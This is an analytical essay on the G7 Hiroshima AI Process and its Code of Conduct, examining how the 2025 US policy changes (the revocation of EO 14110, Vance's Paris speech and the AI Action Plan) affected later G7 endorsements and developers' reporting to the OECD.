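# Did the 2025 US policy shift undo the G7 Hiroshima AI Process?

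## What the G7 agreed in 2023 and what it left open

The Hiroshima AI Process ("the Process") is an effort by the Group of Seven (G7) to agree on common guidance for organisations that develop advanced AI. It began in May 2023, during Japan's presidency of the group. Its best-known product is a voluntary Code of Conduct listing 11 actions for developers, which the G7 leaders published on 30 October 2023. The European Union, which was then writing a binding AI law, accepted the Code. So did the United States, which relied mostly on voluntary measures. In 2025 a new US administration changed the country's AI policy at home and abroad. Whether that change undid the Process depends in part on how much the G7 had agreed.

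The seven countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The G7 has no founding treaty and cannot pass laws. Its leaders and ministers issue joint statements, and each government decides how to act on them at home. The EU is not one of the seven, but it takes part in the meetings. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, described the G7 as the seven countries and the EU in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, endorsed the leaders' statement on the Process, but this did not bind the EU's legislators, who were still negotiating their own rules.

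### Two ways of governing AI

The Commission had proposed those rules, the EU AI Act, in April 2021. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places heavy duties on high-risk uses. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and technical documentation, and put each system through a conformity assessment before selling it in the EU. According to Covington (2023), a law firm that advises technology companies, European Parliament committees added requirements in May 2023 for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The EU institutions reached a political compromise on the Act on 8 December 2023, more than five weeks after the Code of Conduct came out.

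The United States had no comparable law. Federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, applied older statutes to AI in the sectors they oversaw. According to Schildkraut and Millar (2023) in *The Illusion of International Consensus*, the most important contrast is that US statutes mostly name an outcome to avoid, such as unlawful discrimination in lending, and leave the method to the business, whereas the EU AI Act also prescribes much of the method.

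For the most advanced models, the Biden administration relied on company pledges. Seven leading developers made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more companies joined them two months later. The Federal Trade Commission could potentially enforce these pledges by treating a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. EO 14110, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, added some reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models, but the American system remained much less prescriptive than the European one.

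### From Hiroshima to the Code of Conduct

G7 governments acknowledged this difference before the Process existed. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), issued on 30 April, the digital ministers wrote that policy instruments for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members" and stressed the importance of international discussions on interoperability, which would let work done to meet one jurisdiction's AI rules count towards meeting another's. The leaders repeated this sentence almost word for word in their Hiroshima communiqué that May. They then told their ministers to set up the Process as a working group on generative AI, in cooperation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy research body, and the Global Partnership on AI. They asked for discussions by the end of the year and suggested topics such as copyright, transparency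 and disinformation, but did not mention a code of conduct.

The plan for a code came from a different forum later that month, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. At its meeting in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, announced that the EU and the United States would work together on a voluntary code. According to Covington, the two sides planned to present the finished text to G7 leaders as a joint proposal, with non-binding standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency.

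Both sides justified a voluntary code by saying that legislation would take too long. Vestager warned that the EU's law would have no effect for two or three years even "in the best possible case", according to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023). Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said there is nearly always a gap between the arrival of a technology and the laws that deal with it. But European officials could see the code as a stopgap until legislation already on its way took effect, while American officials had no such legislation in view.

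The drafting also began less jointly than the announcement implied. In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (Hendrix, 2023), Mark Scott, a Politico reporter who attended the meeting, said that the Commission had written the two-page briefing note by itself and that Vestager had handed it to Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, over lunch. It was unclear whether the Commerce Department and the White House would agree to it. Scott expected difficulty in getting both sides to accept anything "beyond platitudes".

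What happened next is less well documented. Schildkraut and Millar write that the EU reportedly wanted the code to track the requirements of the EU AI Act, and that the United States resisted. This is weak evidence by itself, because they give it one sentence, as hearsay, and do not say which requirements were in dispute. It is consistent with what Scott had observed in June and with the text the G7 eventually published, which has no category of high-risk uses and no conformity assessment. However, a voluntary code might have lacked those features anyway.

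The next public record is the ministerial statement of 7 September 2023, in which the G7's digital ministers committed to writing a code and listed ten principles it might be based on. By October the list had grown to 11, with a new principle covering training data, personal data and intellectual property. The G7 had also widened the first principle from safety measures before deployment to managing risk throughout a system's life. It had qualified other principles, so that developers should watermark AI-generated content "where technically feasible" and adopt international technical standards "where appropriate". The published texts do not show which government asked for which change.

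In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued on 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed the Code of Conduct and called on developers to commit to applying it. They also asked ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year, and the ministers endorsed it on 1 December. *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the framework's four elements: an OECD report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles, the Code of Conduct, and cooperation on projects. The principles now addressed everyone who builds, deploys or uses AI, and a twelfth principle encouraged digital literacy and responsible use.

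In their statement of 1 December 2023, the G7 ministers added a work plan to seek support from other governments, publish a list of the organisations that committed to the Code of Conduct, and develop a proposal for monitoring tools. The Friends Group of supporting countries and the Reporting Framework, an OECD questionnaire for developers, came later.

### The 11 actions

The G7 numbered the actions in the Code of Conduct but did not group them. By purpose, they sort roughly as follows.

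| Purpose | Actions, with their numbers |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risk | Test for risks and mitigate them throughout a system's life (1); look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release (2); secure models and data against outsiders and insiders (6) |
| Informing other people | Publish capabilities and limitations (3); share information about incidents (4); disclose governance and risk policies (5); help users to recognise AI-generated content (7) |
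| Steering research and development | Prioritise safety research (8); work on problems such as climate, health and education (9); advance technical standards (10) |
| Protecting data and rights | Manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property (11) |

Some of the actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* are quite specific. Under action 1, developers should combine internal testing with independent external testing at several points before release. The methods include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The G7 also listed risks that developers should consider, including models that make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that help attackers find and exploit software flaws, and models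 that copy themselves or train other models.

Under action 3, a developer should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of its safety evaluations and red-teaming results. Action 6 includes limits on access to model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

Schildkraut and Millar describe the result as high-level principles rather than concrete requirements. That description seems accurate for levels of risk, because the G7 set no threshold above which a developer should hold a model back, and it qualified many of the actions with "as appropriate". It seems less accurate for disclosure, since an outsider can check whether a company has published a report on a new model and what the report contains.

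Supporters in the US and Europe could each present the code's 11 actions as an extension of their own system. The American AI company Inflection wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the White House commitments of July 2023 and gave them global reach. The European Commission presented it as complementing the binding rules in the EU AI Act, and von der Leyen said it reflected EU values. These descriptions are compatible as long as no one has to say whether the 11 actions should eventually become law.

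### The clause on different jurisdictions

The G7 left implementation to each jurisdiction in one sentence near the start of the Code of Conduct: "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions in different ..." The ministers had been more explicit in September, when they said approaches might range "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments, and various other instruments".

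The sentence gives governments wide latitude. For the transparency reports in action 3, the EU could require similar documentation by law and penalise companies that failed to produce it, while the United States could rely on companies' own promises to publish. Both would be implementing the action. A government could also switch methods, or repeal a domestic measure, without breaching the text. But the latitude covers only how governments implement the actions, so a government that rejected the actions themselves, or told its companies to ignore them, could not easily use the sentence as a defence.

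Clauses of this kind are common in international guidance on AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the G7's sentence with guidelines from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which emphasised that they do not supersede its members' laws. So the clause alone does not show that G7 governments were hiding a disagreement.

The G7 governments agreed on a shared aim, "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and on a common list of risks and voluntary actions for developers. They also promised to keep the text under review, promote it, and develop proposals for monitoring. They called on developers to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". This wording implies further government action but does not commit anyone to legislation.

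The G7 did not agree on a common law, a regulator, penalties or a duty on states to make developers comply. The Code of Conduct uses "must" only once, to say that states must meet obligations they already had under international human rights law. Schildkraut and Millar point out that the G7 also did not settle on a definition of foundation models or generative AI.

Interoperability remained an aspiration. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) names it as a key objective of the Process. In April 2023 the G7's digital ministers endorsed an action plan for interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI and said they intended to support work that fosters it, such as the OECD's comparison of AI frameworks. But the idea appears only once in the Code of Conduct, in a passage on technical standards for identifying AI-generated content. No government committed to accepting compliance with another's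 rules as compliance with its own.

### "Undone" and "papered over"

Schildkraut and Millar concluded from this that there was no consensus on how to regulate advanced AI, while Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw a promising signal of international alignment. These conclusions lead to different accounts of what the 2025 US policy shift could have damaged.

The United States undid the Process only if it left, or stopped supporting, an agreement that had made a difference. A formal withdrawal would be the clearest evidence that it had done so. Refusing to join G7 statements that reaffirm the Code of Conduct, opposing the OECD's monitoring work, or pressing American companies to stop taking part would also count. If those companies dropped out unprompted, that would be weaker evidence, since they might have commercial reasons. Repealing a domestic order would not be enough, because the G7 never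 required any member to have one. Evidence that the agreement had mattered would also be needed, such as developers testing or disclosing more because of it.

The claim that the G7 text hid a disagreement without settling it can be tested mostly with evidence from before the 2025 US policy shift. Drafting records that show the EU and the United States divided over binding rules would support it, as would wording that each could sign without changing its plans. A lack of progress on interoperability during 2024 would be especially strong evidence, because the Biden administration was still in office and no change of president could explain it. Practical steps that year towards recognising each other's rules would count against the claim. Ministers' open statements from April 2023 onwards that their approaches might vary also count against it, though less strongly, because they look more like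 an agreement to differ than an attempt at concealment.

Both claims could be true, since a government can abandon a voluntary list that left the question of law open. The second could also be true without the first. If the United States kept endorsing the Code of Conduct after January 2025 while attacking European-style regulation, it would have been using the latitude that every member accepted in 2023.

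## Three US acts of 2025: the revoked order, the Paris speech and the AI Action Plan

Between January and July 2025, the Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110, spoke against heavy AI regulation at an international summit in Paris, and published an AI Action Plan that criticised the work of international bodies. The three acts differed in legal force, and only some concerned the G7.

### EO 14110 and its revocation

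President Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 leaders published the Code of Conduct. Most of the order required federal agencies to write guidance, hire staff or study risks, but Section 4.2 also affected companies. In that section, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). This meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

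A company had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from theft or attack. It also had to report red-team test results and what it had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, wrote guidance on testing, these reports had to include any tests the company had run for risks involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The G7 Code of Conduct listed several of the same risks.

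Biden set a temporary threshold for the duty, which Commerce could change. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government, whereas action 3 of the Code of Conduct asks them to publish, so a developer could have complied with section 4.2 without publishing. Unlike the Code, section 4.2 was compulsory, but it gave Commerce no power to delay or block a model's release.

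In Section 11, on foreign policy, Biden told the Secretary of State to lead efforts to establish "a strong international framework" for AI, partly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those US companies had already made. The State Department was also to help develop common regulatory and accountability principles for foreign nations. Other agencies were to produce a plan for technical standards, a guide to AI in developing countries, a research agenda and a plan for protecting critical infrastructure. The section did not name the G7 or the Process, but its instruction on voluntary commitments fairly describes what US diplomats had just been doing in the G7.

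President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the 59th of 78 orders and memoranda on subjects including refugee resettlement and Arctic oil leasing. In the opening section Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but he gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention the G7.

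Trump issued the replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under EO 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Where that would take time, they were to grant all available exemptions in the meantime.

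The review matters because Biden had told Commerce to impose the reporting duty on companies, rather than imposing it himself. The revocation removed that instruction at once, but anything Commerce had already required remained until someone reviewed it.

| Part of EO 14110 | What Biden ordered | Position after 23 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest models (section 4.2) | Commerce to make developers report training, security and test results | Instruction gone and not replaced; any existing requirements under review |
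| Computing clusters (section 4.2) | Commerce to make owners report location and capacity | Instruction gone and not replaced; any existing requirements under review |
| Cloud services (section 4.2) | Commerce to propose rules making US providers report certain large training runs by foreign customers | Instruction gone; the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, its legal basis, still in force |
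| Diplomacy (section 11) | State Department to promote voluntary commitments and an international framework | Instruction gone; no instruction to oppose either |
| Standards, development and infrastructure (section 11) | Agencies to produce plans and guides, mostly within 270 or 365 days | Most deadlines already past; the results under review |

The Code of Conduct did not depend on any of these provisions. The G7 had finished negotiating it by the day Biden signed the order, so the US cannot have relied on section 11 for its authority to take part. The G7 addressed the 11 actions to developers, who could follow them whether or not Commerce asked for reports. The clause on different jurisdictions also left members free to repeal domestic measures.

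It is less clear what happened to American diplomacy in support of the Code. The State Department's work to promote it in 2024 might count as an action taken under section 11, in which case the review covered it. But Trump did not tell diplomats to stop such work, and he did not mention the G7 in the replacement order.

Revoking the order removed one legal reason for American companies that ignored the Code to keep records of their tests. For almost 15 months, the order had directed the federal government to collect some of the information that developers should disclose under the Code.

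### Vance's speech in Paris

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with President Emmanuel Macron of France as host and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India as co-host. It was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in the UK in 2023 and was separate from the G7. Vice President JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the second day. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has a transcript.

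Vance began by distancing himself from the first summit, saying he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", that AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would pursue AI policies that favoured workers.

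Vance opposed heavy regulation, arguing that it would deter innovators from taking risks and protect large companies from competition. He said that established firms often asked most aggressively for safety rules, and that politicians should ask whether such rules served the public or the firms. The concern about competition is reasonable for rules with high fixed costs, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. It is a weaker objection to a voluntary code, which a start-up can decline to follow, although customers or investors might still come to expect compliance.

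Vance's examples of bad regulation were European. He criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for its rules on removing content and "so-called misinformation". He said the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs. He also responded to reports that foreign governments might tighten their rules for US technology companies, saying "America cannot and will not accept that."

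He did not name the EU AI Act, the G7 or the Process, and he did not criticize the text of the Code of Conduct. The AI Act seems an obvious target of his general remarks about regulation, but the two laws he attacked were about platforms and personal data.

The speech was harder to reconcile with the Code's priorities. Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", whereas much of the Code is about finding and reducing risk. He qualified this near the end, saying he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also said that the United States wanted partners and that building trust would require "international regulatory regimes" that encouraged AI development.

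Accounts of Vance's Paris speech emphasised different things. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argued in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that the offer of partnership was perhaps the most important part, because it gave Europe a chance to change course. PBS, in *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit*, described a widening rift between the United States, Europe and China. Both accounts fit the transcript, in which Vance offered cooperation largely on the condition that Europe regulate less.

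Macron replied in his closing address, after Vance had left. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said that he also favoured cutting red tape but that trustworthy AI still needed regulation.

### The declaration that the US and UK did not sign

The summit's declaration was broad, and so was its range of signatories. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories set out three principles: science, solutions based on open AI models, and policy standards "in line with international frameworks". They also linked AI to the UN's development goals and called for it to be ethical, safe and based on human rights. The EU had decided to endorse the statement before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted in favour by 6 February.

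About 60 national governments signed, including China's, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. According to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, the US government declined to give its reasons, and the two countries had apparently refused for opposite reasons. Vance's speech is the best available guide to American thinking, but he did not explain the refusal in it.

The British government gave reasons for not signing, which Baroness Twycross, a UK minister, repeated five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. In *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham* (2025), she wrote that the UK agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. However, it had found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in the text, and thought that the signatories had not dealt adequately with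 harder questions about national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

The UK said it refused to sign because the declaration did too little on governance and security. If that was its reason, a missing signature alone is poor evidence that a government had turned against international AI governance. The US refusal is stronger evidence when combined with Vance's speech, but the declaration came from a different forum, with many more signatories than the G7 has members, and the United States did not give up any G7 commitment by not signing it.

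The refusal had no legal effect because the declaration was not binding. Diplomatically, it left the United States outside a text that both the EU and China had accepted. The OECD had launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, so the launch does not show how the dispute affected the Process.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump had ordered in January came out on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan mostly recommends actions for federal agencies, so it did not by itself place new duties on companies or foreign governments. The administration also explained in it why it had revoked EO 14110, saying the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The administration apparently objected as much to where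 the order might lead as to the reports it required.

The third part of the plan is about diplomacy and security. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the administration listed six bodies that had proposed frameworks or strategies for AI:

- the United Nations
- the OECD
- the G7
- the G20, a larger group of major economies
- the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards
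- ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names

The AI Action Plan said that the United States supported "likeminded nations working together" on AI in line with shared values. But it said that "too many of these efforts" had advocated burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct" that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

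The administration did not name the Process or say which complaint applied to which body, but there is a good case for reading the second complaint as a criticism of the Process. The G7 is on the list, and its best-known AI document is called a code of conduct. The OECD, which runs the Reporting Framework for that code, is also on the list. The word "vague" is also close to Schildkraut and Millar's view of the Code.

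The phrase "cultural agendas" is more difficult to match to the Code, much of which is about testing, security and disclosure. In another part of the plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk, which suggests what the phrase may cover. Climate is one of the problems the G7 encouraged developers to work on in action 9, and disinformation was among the topics G7 leaders gave the Process in May 2023. An official looking for objectionable material in the Code could therefore find some, but it would be a small share of the text.

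Other details suggest that the criticism was not aimed at the G7. The heading is about China, which is not a member, and the complaint about facial recognition fits a technical standards body better than a meeting of seven democracies. The administration also criticized "too many of these efforts" rather than all of them. The G7 seems a natural example of the like-minded cooperation that the passage supports.

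Some later descriptions of the passage are stronger than its wording. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes it as opposition to international bodies creating any AI governance frameworks. But the passage recommends only that the State and Commerce departments "leverage the U.S. position" in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies and argue there for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, which would be hard to do from outside. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* judges the administration to be more annoyed by regulation and codes of conduct than by Chinese influence, but recognises that the plan recommends working through the bodies it criticises.

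In the rest of the third part, the administration proposed to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and models to applications and standards, to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". It wanted those countries to adopt US export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and suggested secondary tariffs and other trade measures if they supplied restricted technology that American firms could not. It preferred to set new controls through agreements among groups of countries rather than through "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". One expert in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* welcomed the administration's aim of countering China in governance bodies but objected that it treated partners largely as potential customers or obstacles.

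This cooperation differs from the Process, in which G7 governments agreed on what developers should do about risk. The administration mostly used the plan to ask allies to buy American technology and keep it from rivals. A country could do both, but the plan gave US diplomats many specific tasks on exports and none on promoting the Code of Conduct.

US policy changed less on the risks themselves. The administration warned that the most powerful models might help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit within NIST, test such models in partnership with their developers. It also called for research on interpretability, better evaluations, protection of AI systems against attack, and the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities. A company that did these things would carry out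 parts of actions 1, 4, 6 and 8 of the Code. The main difference from EO 14110 was that the administration sought developers' cooperation on testing and did not restore the compulsory reports.

### How directly each act bore on the Process

Of the three acts, only the revocation withdrew a legal instrument. It was a domestic act and did not change the G7's text, but it ended a standing instruction to promote voluntary commitments abroad. The Paris speech was rhetoric aimed mainly at European law, and the refusal to sign the declaration was a diplomatic act outside the G7.

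The AI Action Plan bore most directly on the Process, because in it the administration named the G7 and the OECD, criticised "codes of conduct" in the same paragraph, and told two departments how to act in such bodies. But the plan did not announce a withdrawal, oppose the Reporting Framework or ask American companies to stop taking part. The instruction was also so loose that a US delegate could cite it either to endorse the Code of Conduct as a voluntary alternative to European regulation, or to demand that the G7 rewrite the Code because it was too vague and too concerned with climate and disinformation.

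## What the United States endorsed and companies reported after the shift

Between June 2025 and May 2026, the Trump administration joined one G7 leaders' statement and two ministerial declarations that mentioned the Process approvingly. It joined both declarations after using its AI Action Plan to criticise vague "codes of conduct". Over roughly the same period, several of the largest American AI developers answered the OECD's questions about how they apply the Code of Conduct, most of them twice.

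### The G7 texts from June 2025 to October 2026

G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, five weeks before the AI Action Plan came out. Their *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025), issued on 17 June, endorsed the Process briefly and in general terms. The leaders left it out of the main text, but in an annex on AI adoption they planned to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process" to foster trust. They had mainly smaller firms and their customers in mind, and promised to turn shared principles into "concrete tools for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises).

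Ministers were more specific in Montréal on 9 December. In the G7's *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2025), they "recognize the role of the Code of Conduct Reporting Framework" in building users' trust. They also noted interest in its "continued uptake" and encouraged the OECD to help readers understand the reports. American officials took part in the meeting, according to The Quantum Insider's *Canada, G7 Advance Quantum, AI and Digital Infrastructure Cooperation in Montréal Talks* (2025). Less than five months after the AI Action Plan, the administration had accepted a sentence praising reporting on a code of conduct. The ministers also credited "voluntary actions by AI providers", which may have made the sentence easier for the administration to accept.

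The G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), issued in Paris on 29 May 2026, contains the warmest language. In it, ministers "commend the revised Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework" and call it a key platform for making approaches to AI risk more coherent, though they only "acknowledge" the Process itself. They also welcomed the Friends Group's work and planned talks on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the United States among the participants and records that the meeting adopted the declaration.

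Less than three weeks later, G7 leaders met at Evian, France. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) gave one paragraph to frontier AI models, the most capable of the day. It asked finance ministers, central bankers and cybersecurity experts to study the risks and opportunities, and did not mention the Process. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. The United States applied export controls to some of those models the same month. The statement's omission of the Process is weak evidence that the G7 had lost interest, since the statement was about economic growth and ministers had just dealt with the Process in Paris.

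The digital ministers met again online on 20 October 2026, with the United States taking part. This time France, which held the G7 presidency, issued a chair's statement on AI, and the ministers adopted no joint declaration on it. A chair's statement gives the chair's account of a discussion and does not commit every participant to its wording.

France treated the Process and the May declaration as the basis for closer cooperation and listed the Reporting Framework among existing efforts the G7 could use, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026). The ministers had discussed what developers could do about risk before and after releasing a model, and how governments could share information about incidents. They had also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious developments in frontier AI, but had not decided to create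 one. A month earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said he was talking to other governments about an AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

In one place, the chair attributed to the French presidency alone the judgement that the risks and opportunities of frontier models are by nature global. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), a statement of 9 November from outside the G7 that cites the Process as groundwork, contains almost the same sentence. Its first signatories were Canada, France and four governments from outside the G7, but not the United States. That absence is weak evidence that the Americans had also resisted the sentence in October, because Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Japan, which had started the Process, were missing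 from the first list too, and the call remained open to new endorsements.

### From "safe" to "secure", and back to frontier risks

In 2023 the G7 described its aim as "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. At Kananaskis the leaders wrote "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", and ministers kept those three adjectives in Montréal and Paris. In the Paris declaration, they used "safe" to describe children's lives online but not AI systems.

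The United States seems the most likely source of the change, which fits Vance's remark in February 2025 that he had not come to Paris to talk about AI safety. This is inferred from timing, because the G7 texts do not show who asked for the new wording. Japan's minister, however, still used the old phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" at the October 2026 meeting, according to Akinai.

"Secure" usually suggests protection against attackers, while "safe" also covers accidents and systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. The G7 dropped the word "safe" but left out these additional risks only briefly, so the change was less substantial than it could have been. In Paris, the ministers recognised risks from "design flaws" as well as from cyberattacks, and in October the chair's list of risks included unintended behaviour that might lead to a loss of human control over a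 system.

The G7's priorities changed more clearly than its view of the risks. The 2023 Code was for developers of advanced AI, but the leaders' four commitments at Kananaskis concerned public services, small firms, energy and developing countries. In Montréal, ministers presented a blueprint to help small firms adopt AI and a toolkit for deploying it responsibly. A small firm that uses another company's model cannot carry out many of the Code's 11 actions, such as protecting the model's weights. So in 2025 the G7 mostly used the Process to reassure businesses and customers who might buy AI.

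That emphasis shifted again in 2026. The Paris ministers made secure AI their first priority and adoption their second. They warned that malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The G7 had listed all of these risks in the 2023 Code. By October, the ministers were discussing precautions at every stage of a frontier model's development. The G7's agenda was therefore closer to its 2023 agenda in late 2026 than it had been in 2025, although the October evidence comes from the chair.

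### What American assent proves

G7 governments adopt joint texts by consensus, so any of them can refuse a phrase it dislikes. The Montréal and Paris declarations are therefore good evidence that the administration was willing to accept the Reporting Framework, but poor evidence that it was enthusiastic about it. A government may accept a paragraph it does not care about in return for one it does, and senior politicians may never read the paragraph.

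The ministers' endorsement was also narrower than the leaders' in 2023, because they praised a system for reporting on the Code but did not repeat the leaders' call for developers to commit to following it. Still, the administration joined these texts when it could have refused.

The declarations do not show which government proposed or resisted a passage, so direct evidence of how American officials behaved in the negotiations would be more informative. Japan's account of the Paris meeting summarises the Japanese minister's remarks but no American ones. The University of Toronto's copy of the Paris declaration has two stray square brackets, which may be left over from drafting, since diplomats use brackets to mark disputed wording. Both are in sentences about reliable and affordable energy, far from the passage on the Process, and they do not show who disagreed.

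The Friends Group provides little further evidence of American conduct. The group began in May 2024, and *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 57 countries and one region as members in January 2026. By August it had 69 countries and the EU, according to Akinai. The Partners' Community, a companion body for companies and other organisations, grew from 27 members to 52 by October. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that the Friends Group announced its Action Plan 2026 in Tokyo on 16 March, at the end of its second in-person meeting.

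This growth shows that the Process kept attracting governments after the US policy shift, but joining seems to require little of a country. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 of the group's member countries were not eligible to submit a report to the OECD. None of these accounts describes the United States helping or hindering the group. The closest thing to a stated American position is the Paris declaration, in which the ministers welcomed the group's expansion into developing countries.

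The administration's conduct elsewhere suggests a limit to its support. *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that innovation ministers met in North Carolina in September 2026, while the United States hosted the G20, and called on countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder innovation. That position is compatible with endorsing voluntary reports. The US presidency of the G7 in 2027 will be a harder test. The presidency has the most influence over the agenda, so the administration could let the Process lapse by giving it no time, without objecting to it.

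### How the Reporting Framework works

The Reporting Framework turns the Code's 11 actions into a questionnaire. Organisations answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers in full on its website. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as finding risks, protecting information, handling incidents and labelling AI-generated content. Most were open-ended, and there was no page limit. The OECD encourages organisations to update their reports every year.

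The OECD warns in its public list of reports that it does not review or verify what organisations submit. Taking part does not certify that a company complies with the Code. A report is therefore a company's own unverified description of its practices, though outsiders can quote it back to the company.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, the day before the Paris ministers commended it. According to the OECD (2026), the new version has a simpler structure and separates the questions for companies that develop models from those for companies that build applications or use AI. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD redesigned the framework partly to attract smaller firms, in line with the G7's emphasis on adoption.

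The OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, in April 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. On 2 October 2026 it published reports from 31 organisations under version 2.0, and by 19 November it had added four more. Of the 31, about half had also reported in the first round and nine were French. No French organisation had reported in 2025, so France's G7 presidency may explain much of the increase.

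### Which American developers took part

Seven American organisations reported in the first round, six of them well-known technology companies and one a small research and education service. The record below for the largest American companies comes from the OECD's list.

| Company | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Probably reported |
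| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Salesforce | Reported | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported in October | Pledged, but had not reported |
| Meta | Did not report | Had not reported |
| Nvidia | Did not report | Had not reported |
| xAI | Did not report | Had not reported |

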